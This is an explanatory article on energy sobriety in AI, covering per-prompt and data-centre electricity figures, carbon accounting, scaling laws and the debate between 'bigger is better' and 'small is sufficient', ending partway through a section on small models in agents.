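# Energy sobriety in AI: "bigger is better", "small is sufficient" and the energy each implies

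## How AI uses electricity and what energy sobriety means

Energy sobriety in artificial intelligence (AI) means reducing AI's electricity use by limiting what people ask of it to what they need. In practice, its advocates mostly mean running the smallest model that does a job well enough instead of the most capable one available. The phrase comes from the French *sobriété énergétique*. It is part of a disagreement about the direction of AI between people who think "bigger is better" and people who think "small is sufficient". The disagreement matters for energy because a model's size partly determines how much electricity each use takes.

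### Models, tokens and watt-hours

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, is a long list of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. These numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Small models have a few billion parameters, while the largest have a trillion or more.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Google's equivalent, TPUs) run a question through the model's parameters to produce the first token of the answer. They repeat the calculation for each further token until the answer is complete. Energy use therefore rises with the number of parameters used in each step and with the number of steps. Some designs, such as "mixture-of-experts" models, use only part of their parameters for any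 one token, so their energy use depends less on their total size.

An AI model uses electricity both when developers train it and when people use it. During training, chips process an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the model's parameters. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A training run uses a lot of electricity but eventually ends, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its electricity use grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

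A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Household bills use kilowatt-hours (kWh), or thousands of watt-hours, while national and global statistics use terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours. The energy use of a single AI request is measured in watt-hours and that of the world's data centres in terawatt-hours, which makes it easy to misjudge what one implies for the other.

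### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that all data centres together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. That is slightly more than 1.5% of world demand. Their electricity use rose by 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA now expects them to use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030.

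Most of this electricity does not go to AI, since data centres also hold email, bank records, films and company software. The closest IEA statistic covers "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of servers built around AI chips. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025. The agency projects that it will more than triple from its 2025 level to about 465 TWh in 2030, which implies that they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the data centre total. This could overstate or understate AI's consumption, because AI-focused sites also do other work and some AI runs on ordinary servers elsewhere.

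Not all the electricity reaches a chip. Servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's supply on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and storage and networking equipment use around 5% each. Cooling uses from 7% at the most efficient sites of the large cloud companies to over 30% at less efficient sites that businesses run themselves.

The split of the AI portion between training and inference is less certain. The IEA judges that the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference". Similarly, David Patterson and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that inference took about three fifths of the energy the company used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Both sources miss a great deal because of their age or scope. The companies that have published energy per request have not published how they expect to divide their new capacity between training,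 video, chat and other uses.

The IEA calculates that 10 billion AI requests a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, even at a generous 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use, so short text chats cannot explain the capacity that AI companies are racing to build. The agency infers that most of it must be for other work, such as training, video generation, and agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Restraint applied only to short chats would therefore affect a small share of AI's electricity use.

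### What one prompt takes

Google has published the most detailed measurement of a request from inside a large provider. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, as much as a 100-watt television uses in about nine seconds. They put its carbon emissions at 0.03 grams and its cooling water at 0.26 millilitres, or five drops.

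To get this figure, they recorded the power that Google's machines drew while serving Gemini, including those running the small helper models that classify prompts and rank answers. They added up the energy over a day or more and divided it by the number of prompts. The energy per prompt broke down as follows (the shares do not sum to exactly 100% because of rounding).

| Where the energy went | Wh per median prompt | Share |
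|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines, kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The total is about 1.7 times the energy used by the active chips. Many public benchmarks count little beyond the chips. Google's own figure would have been 0.10 Wh if it had counted that way and sampled only its most efficient data centres. Published estimates for similar requests differ by a factor of ten, partly because researchers do not all count the same things.

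Elsworth and colleagues left out training, the network outside the data centre and the user's own phone or laptop. To get their median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, they ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and took the average for whichever model served the prompt in the middle of the ranking. They chose the median because a small number of long or inefficiently served prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up a simple average. The median is a fair description of a typical request, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total electricity use, because it doesn't reflect the heavy prompts that use much of the energy.

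Outside estimates are similar. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Felipe Oviedo, Juan M. Lavista Ferres and colleagues at Microsoft calculated a median of 0.31 Wh for a query to a very large model, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but did not explain what that figure included. All of these are about a tenth of the 3 Wh that Alex de Vries, a researcher on the energy use of computing, estimated in 2023 from the specifications of older chips.

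The energy used by Google's median prompt also fell 33-fold in the twelve months to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. The model improvements they list include distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Google used it to make its smaller Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models. So part of the reduction came from answering people with smaller models, a change made by Google rather than its users.

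### From energy to carbon

A watt-hour has no fixed climate cost. The usual formula multiplies three quantities:

emissions = chip energy × PUE × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so a PUE of 1.45 means that cooling and other overhead use 45% as much electricity as the computers. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

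The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, an online tool that estimates the footprint of AI models, assumes by default a PUE of 1.45, which it gives as the American average, and on-site gas generators that emit 640 grams per kWh. Under these assumptions, a request that uses 1 Wh (0.001 kWh) emits 0.001 × 1.45 × 640, or 0.93 grams. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) gives a figure of 50 grams per kWh for the hydro and nuclear power that supplies LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer. On a grid like that, with the same PUE, the request emits 0.07 grams.

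Emissions differ almost thirteenfold for the same model and the same answer. A user who stayed with the gas-powered site but switched to a model needing a fifth of the energy would still emit 0.19 grams, more than twice as much as the large model in Finland. Location can therefore matter more than model choice for carbon emissions. PUE matters much less, because using the IEA's United States average of 1.30 would lower both results by only a tenth.

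The formula has two weak points. First, PUE covers the building but leaves out the host computers and idle machines, which in Google's case added more than 50% to the chips' energy, so an estimate that starts from the chips alone will be too low. Second, "carbon intensity" can mean two things. The grids that supply Google's data centres averaged 345 grams per kWh in 2024, but the company reports 94 after crediting itself with the clean power it buys. Google's published figure for a prompt uses the lower number. With the higher one, the electricity for a median prompt would emit about 0.08 grams instead of 0.02.

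The request on Finland's clean grid takes as much electricity as the one beside the gas generator, and it is electricity that others could have used. Advocates of sobriety care about this because they want to reduce the amount of energy people demand, whatever its source.

### Where the idea of sobriety comes from

The French word *sobriété* means moderation, and French energy specialists gave it a technical sense in the 2000s. The négaWatt association, founded in 2001, ranked the ways to cut a country's energy use. The first is sobriety, which means asking for less energy, for example by turning off the lights in an empty office. The second is efficiency, which means meeting the remaining demand with less waste, for example by fitting better bulbs. The third is generating that energy from renewable sources.

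The Shift Project, a Paris think tank, applied the idea to computing in a 2018 report on *sobriété numérique*, or digital sobriety. It argued that efficiency gains in digital technology were not keeping pace with growth in use. It recommended buying the least powerful equipment that would do the job, replacing it as rarely as possible, and cutting back on unnecessary uses that consume a lot of energy. The first of these is very close to what "small is sufficient" recommends for models.

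The group's widely quoted 2019 figure for the emissions from half an hour of streamed video was eight times too high because the group had confused bits with bytes. George Kamiya, then an analyst at the IEA, argued that the true value was far lower still. Digital sobriety nevertheless entered French policy. A 2021 law on the environmental footprint of digital technology added it to the school curriculum, and in October 2022, with Russian gas cut off, the government launched a national sobriety plan to reduce energy use by 10% in two years.

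Climate researchers writing in English usually say "sufficiency". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defined it in 2022 as policies and daily practices that avoid demand for energy, materials, land and water while securing well-being for everyone within the planet's limits. This definition requires that people have enough as well as limiting what they use, while the French term mainly emphasizes the limit.

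AI researchers came to the question separately, through the computation their own experiments required. In *Green AI* (2020), Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni gave the name "Red AI" to research that improves accuracy by using ever more computation. They described the computation behind a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments run to tune the settings. They asked researchers to report this computation and to judge work on efficiency as well as accuracy, but they did not ask anyone to give up Red AI. Their equation also leaves out the electricity a model uses over years of public use, which is now the larger part of its consumption.

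"Frugal AI", the third term in use, overlaps with the other two. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as meeting a fixed requirement with minimal resources while keeping a safety margin. The designer first settles the requirement, then asks whether the job needs AI at all, and only then picks the smallest sufficient model. Ravindran and colleagues want no loss of quality and prefer "impactful innovation over imposed restraint", whereas the French tradition makes restraint the goal.

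### Which acts count as sobriety

Suppose a company uses a large model to sort incoming customer emails by subject. It could cut the electricity in several ways.

It could run the same model on a newer chip, which would give the emails the same labels using less electricity. This is efficiency on any definition, because nobody has asked the model to do less. Users can also get this kind of saving without making any decision, because chips keep improving. The IEA finds that leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade.

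The company could stop using AI to sort its emails. If it stops sorting them altogether, because a single shared inbox turns out to work, that is sobriety in the strict French sense, since it no longer wants the sorting or uses energy on it. If it replaces the model with a list of keywords, the emails still get sorted, with a tool that uses less energy. Ravindran and colleagues would call that frugal, though a négaWatt engineer might call it efficiency.

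The company could also switch to a smaller model. Whether that counts as efficiency or sobriety depends on how the service is defined. If the service is correctly sorted emails, and the small model sorts them just as well, the switch is efficiency because the company gets the same service for less energy. If the service is access to the most capable model available, the switch is sobriety because the company has accepted less than it could have had, not needing more. The literature also classifies the switch in different ways. The IEA lists "rightsizing models" among the strategies in its High Efficiency scenario, Ravindran and colleagues treat it as the last step of frugal design, and advocates of "small is sufficient" call it sobriety.

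A workable test of energy sobriety is whether someone knowingly gives up capability. A customer who picks a small model, knowing that the large one would do slightly better, is practicing sobriety. If Google answers a prompt with a distilled model and the user doesn't notice, the user hasn't knowingly given anything up, though the electricity saved may be the same.

Whether choosing a smaller model counts as sobriety matters most for total energy use. Sobriety in négaWatt's sense limits demand. A smaller model, like a more efficient chip, uses less energy per request, but the company can still send ten times as many requests. Most advice on model selection sets no limit on total use, but Ravindran and colleagues propose a cap on total resource consumption alongside their smaller models.

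## "Bigger is better": the claim and the case for it

People who think "bigger is better" doubt that the electricity saved by choosing a less capable model is worth the loss, and their argument has four steps:

1. A model's performance improves predictably as its developers add parameters, data and computation.
2. Over time, general methods that can use more computation beat specialised methods that cannot.
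3. The most valuable tasks need the best model available.
4. So developers should build the largest models they can, and people should use them.

The last step joins two conclusions, that companies should build large models and that they should run them on every request. A good argument for the first does not necessarily support the second, because a company could build a very large model and then serve the public with small ones distilled from it, much as Google does with Gemini Flash.

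### Where the view comes from

The modern form of the view goes back to AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. They trained a neural network of about 60 million parameters, large for its day, on two graphics chips (GPUs) designed for video games, and won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They expected to do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, quote this line as an early statement of a belief they think has gone too far.

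Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), turned the expectation into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The main reason, he argued, is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as though they will always have the computers they have now, so they build human knowledge into their programs to improve performance. Then much more computation becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it do better. In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs.

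Sutton's rule concerns which methods improve as computation gets cheaper. It doesn't imply that the largest model is right for a particular job today. Varoquaux and colleagues also object that AI has grown not only because computation has become cheaper but also because companies spend more on it. The difference affects electricity use. A chip that does twice the work per watt lets a developer double the computation with no extra power, whereas buying twice as many of the same chip doubles the power.

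### What the scaling laws predict

The claim that performance improves predictably rests on experiments. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, a stage called pretraining, and score its predictions with a number called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. The loss would be 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%.

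Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, and the formula assumes that the model has plenty of data. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. Doubling N cuts the loss by 5%. The loss follows laws of the same form for data and training computation, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Ten times the data cuts the loss by 20%, and ten times the training computation, used in the best way, cuts it by 11%.

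The table below applies the parameter formula. Its last column uses the same paper's estimate that running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% | 2 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% | 20 billion |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 18.7% | 200 billion |
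| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 24.5% | 2 trillion |

Every row but the first goes beyond the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained, and the values depend on how they split text into tokens. The table therefore illustrates the curve and should not be read as a forecast for any real model.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's training schedule, which was the same length for every model and so made training on less text look worse than it was.

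To test this result, DeepMind built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

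Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The last two terms shrink as the parameters (N) and training tokens (D) increase. E stays the same however large the model gets, because even an ideal model cannot predict text perfectly.

### Steady progress or diminishing returns

Supporters and critics of scale can accept the same curve and draw opposite conclusions from it.

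A power law is a straight line on a chart with both axes marked in multiples of ten. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the line bending at the upper end of their range, though they expected it to flatten eventually. This regularity is unusually useful to developers, because a series of small, cheap runs gives them an idea of what a very expensive one will achieve. In the table, each tenfold increase in parameters adds more to the typical probability than the one before it (4.3 points, then 5.1, then 5.8), although the gains look small on some other measures.

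Critics point to the growth in resources that the same formula implies. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters, or about a million times the training computation, and each 16% cut takes ten times the operations per token. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, therefore describes the exponents as diminishing returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, warns that different experimental conditions can give different slopes, so the law is a local fit to data and not a theorem.

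The disagreement is about how valuable a lower loss is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks it is very valuable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. To support this, he published a chart of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Scaling laws let a developer predict the loss of the next model, but nobody can tell from that loss what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

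### Parameters, training computation and computation per answer

"Bigger" usually refers to a model's number of parameters, but it can also refer to the amount of computation used to train the model or to produce each answer. A developer can increase one of these without increasing the others.

Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same training computation at very different sizes. In 2024 Meta used far more computation for a model's size when it trained the smallest of its Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is almost a hundred times the 160 billion that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter would have suggested. The result was an unusually good model that takes little computation to run.

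Computation per answer is the oldest of the three. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through an enormous number of positions during the game, without a language model or a training run. A current model can use more computation on an answer through a reasoning mode, which writes out long intermediate steps first. Its operator can also run many copies as agents that try different approaches and check each other's work.

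OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows how far this can go. The problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found such a breakdown, and OpenAI's team had the result checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reported that the agents needed 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent.

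The result is evidence that spending a very large amount of computation on one question can produce something valuable. It doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI also used a better model than the public had. Nobody has reported what 100 agents, or 10,000 agents on a weaker model, would have found.

### Evidence from the frontier

The best current argument for using the most capable model is that it can do work that recent predecessors could not. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research institute. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Anyone who settled for mid-2025 models in mathematics would have missed almost all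 of this improvement.

Long tasks strengthen the argument because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A customer comparing the two models on single questions would hardly notice a difference. Real agents can often catch and repair their own mistakes, so the gap is smaller in practice, but it is still a good reason for companies to pay for the best model when a failed task costs far more than the electricity.

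Pretraining also seems to have room left to improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. However, OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka reads the figures as proof that pretraining has not hit a plateau, but would still like to see the loss plotted against training computation. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got the lower loss by using more computation or by training better.

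Most of the evidence from frontier models has the same gap. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's parameter count, so its scores support using the newest and best model, but the largest only by inference. There also isn't always a single best model. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 on the institute's general index of capabilities, with a score of 166, and on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering.

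### How much of the progress came from scale

OpenAI's models offer a way to separate the effect of larger pretraining from that of other improvements. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures that Anthropic published, lists each model's pretraining loss alongside its score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
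| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a larger model, had a 3% lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which taught the reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. So greater size helped, but OpenAI gained more by training models to use more computation per answer.

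The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss figures that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

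Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better designs, data and training techniques that reach the same ability with less computation. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

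This fits poorly with the simple version of "bigger is better", in which the developer with the largest training run gets the best model. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the count includes reinforcement learning, which removes one possible loophole. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Models below 10²⁶ may also still be enormous by the standards of 2022, since that threshold is more than 170 times the computation that DeepMind used for Gopher. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

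Progress in algorithms also depends on scale, because some algorithms work much better in large training runs, and researchers limited to small runs may not learn how useful they are. One example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, experiments put its advantage in computing efficiency at about 6 times in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times in runs of 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the runs of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, gives about 91 times.

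Finding better algorithms takes computation too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. With the same staff, doubling the computation for experiments would speed progress up by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, not measurements. Still, a company that trains its released models with modest runs can need a great many chips for the experiments behind them.

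### What each kind of growth costs in energy

The scaling-law papers give a rough way to compare the costs. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Ignoring some work that grows with the length of the text,

operations to train ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

operations per answer ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per agent × number of agents

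For a mixture-of-experts model, the formulas include only the parameters used to process each token. Electricity use isn't exactly proportional to the number of operations, since chips carry out some operations far more efficiently than others, but the formulas show which uses of electricity recur.

A model with more parameters needs more computation for every answer. Under the 2020 scaling law, multiplying the parameters by ten lowers the loss by 16%, but it also requires about ten times as many operations per token. If people sent all their requests to the larger model, including the easy ones, most of the extra electricity would go to answers that a smaller model could also have got right.

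A model's final training run happens once, and more training can reduce the computation needed for each answer. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as Gopher but needs only a quarter as much per token to run. Under the formulas, the computation used to answer requests overtakes that used for training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. At 500 tokens a request, the 10 billion daily requests in the IEA's calculation would pass Chinchilla's threshold of 4.2 trillion tokens in less than a day. Extra training at a fixed size is therefore worthwhile for a popular model but not for one that few people use. The formulas leave out the experiments that come before the final run, so a company's total computation for training is higher.

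Computation per answer has no natural limit, because a user can always ask for longer reasoning or more agents. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes run in the millions of dollars. OpenAI has not published how much electricity the run used. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, and the chip draws 1.2 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, then $1 million of computing uses roughly 0.4 GWh (400,000 kWh). That is about as much as 1.7 billion median Gemini prompts, but less than a millionth of what the world's data centres used in 2025. A few such runs therefore add little to the total, but the increase would be much larger if companies routinely put thousands of agents on ordinary problems.

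The computation needed for an answer depends on the number of tokens written as well as the model's size. A model with a tenth of the parameters that writes ten times as many tokens needs about as many operations as the larger model.

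## "Small is sufficient": the claim and the case for it

People who think "small is sufficient" can fully accept the scaling laws. They claim that on most tasks a much smaller model does nearly as well as the largest one, and that the difference is rarely worth the extra electricity, money and chips.

The fullest statement of this view comes from Gaël Varoquaux of the French research institute Inria, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. Their paper was posted in 2024 and published at the FAccT conference in 2025. They dispute the assumptions that AI improves because it gets bigger and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They accept that scale is useful "in some cases", but argue that researchers give it too much attention and undervalue other work. Ravindran and colleagues, whose frugal AI framework draws on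 the paper, conclude that scaling should be neither the default nor always discouraged.

### Three costs of the race for scale

The growth in computation bears directly on energy use. Varoquaux and colleagues estimate that the parameter count of the largest highly cited models grew 4.8-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, while the price of the memory needed to hold them barely moved in a decade. At that pace, they calculate, large models would be 6.5 million times bigger in ten years.

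That pace has not lasted. If it had, models would have grown from the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to about 2 quadrillion in 2026, some two thousand times the size of a trillion-parameter model. Developers now put much of their extra computation into reinforcement learning and longer answers. Electricity use is still a concern, but parameter counts are less useful for estimating it than they were in 2024.

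The other two harms are a narrower field of research and a concentration of power. Reviewers of scientific papers ask for experiments at a scale that few universities can afford, so academics come to depend on industry for computing. Work that doesn't need scale, such as improving the accuracy of a model's uncertainty estimates, loses prestige. Money also goes to the companies that own the chips. According to figures that Varoquaux and colleagues collected, AI start-ups pay up to 80–90% of the capital from their early funding rounds to cloud providers, and three large cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023.

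These last two problems have little to do with electricity. Someone who fears that a few companies will control AI has a reason to prefer small models even if they save no energy, but the energy argument for small models needs evidence that they perform tasks well enough.

### Where performance levels off

The main evidence is six charts of performance against scale. Varoquaux and colleagues took results from public benchmarks and contests, and fitted a curve to approximate the best score at each size. The curves rise with size and then flatten.

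| Task | Measure of scale | Scale at which a model performs well |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs in medical scans | Memory used | 1 GB |
| Finding objects in photographs | Model size | 0.7 GB |
| Labelling every part of a scene | Model size | Up to 3 GB |
| Predicting from tables of data | Training time | Tree-based models do best, and quickly |
| Turning text into numbers that capture its meaning | Model size | 1.3 GB |
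| Answering questions about language and knowledge | Model size | More than 20 GB |

At the two bytes per parameter that they assume, 20 GB holds about 10 billion parameters. (They describe this as a model with hundreds of billions, but a model of that size would need hundreds of gigabytes.)

Their method compares entries from different teams and years, so a large model that scores no better than a small one may simply be older or worse trained. They note that models of similar size differ as much as models of different sizes do. This supports their point that scale is only one factor among many, but it also makes it uncertain exactly where a curve flattens.

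Tables, where businesses keep much of their data, provide the clearest case of a method that needs less computation beating a bigger one. Tree-based models, which predict by asking a series of simple questions about the columns, are more accurate than neural networks on typical tables and train much faster. Varoquaux and colleagues explain that the design of these models suits columns of data.

Their other examples come from fields where they think AI could do a lot of good:

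- **Health:** Researchers who tried to predict whether surgery would end a patient's epileptic seizures found no difference in accuracy between logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and deep learning.
- **Education:** In predicting what a student has learned, a model that encoded the student's past exercises at random did better than carefully optimised deep networks.
- **Robotics:** A 2024 robot that learned to serve dishes and do other household jobs from human demonstrations used, among other parts, an image network with 11 million parameters, which takes up 22 MB.

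These cases show that some interesting problems do not need a large model. They are less informative about chatbots, because most of them compare a neural network with a different kind of method, such as logistic regression, which cannot help someone write a letter.

The travel site Booking.com, which Varoquaux and colleagues also cite, may be a better guide to ordinary use. Its engineers reported in 2019 that beyond a certain point, more accurate models stopped bringing the company more value, and speed and robustness began to matter more. This finding is about usefulness rather than test scores, but it comes from one company's prediction models, before chatbots became common.

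### The price of the next improvement

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that growth in computation is unsustainable, citing an estimate by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. In 2022 the best model mislabelled 9% of the images in ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Thompson and colleagues calculated that cutting this to 5% would take 567 times as much training computation.

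They got there by collecting 1,527 papers and fitting a power law to the models whose computation they could work out. An exponent of 10.8, which they obtained from the hardware each model used, reproduces the figure:

(9% / 5%)^10.8 ≈ 570

When they counted arithmetic operations instead, the exponent was about 12.5, so halving the error took more than 5,000 times the computation (plausible range 1,500 to 17,500). The 567 figure comes from the more optimistic of their two projections. The other assumed that computation grows exponentially as errors fall, and it gave a requirement thousands of times greater.

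Few papers report their computation, so one ImageNet estimate rests on 80 models and the other on 104. Thompson and colleagues counted only training, and they left out generative language models because they wanted tests with exact right and wrong answers. They found that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, about eight years of algorithmic progress would cover the factor of 567 with no extra computation. They did not expect anyone to use that much more computation, and used the figure to argue that researchers need more efficient methods.

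Anthropic's finding that algorithms have contributed more to progress than computation has supports Varoquaux and colleagues' claim that progress comes from more than scale, but it doesn't show that people use less computation to run the resulting models.

### Small models inside agents

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, argue that an agent rarely needs everything its model can do. The software around the model breaks a job into steps, and most steps are narrow and repetitive, such as working out what the user wants, filling in a form for another program, or summarising a document to a template. The instructions for each step restrict a generalist model to a small part of its abilities, so a small model trained for that step could do it instead.

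They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 meant most models under about 10 billion parameters. They cite estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computing operations than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They also give examples of small models that match larger ones on the skills an agent needs, such as Salesforce's xLAM-2, which has 8 billion parameters and beat GPT-4o at calling software tools. They recommend calling a large model selectively, for steps that need broad reasoning or open conversation.

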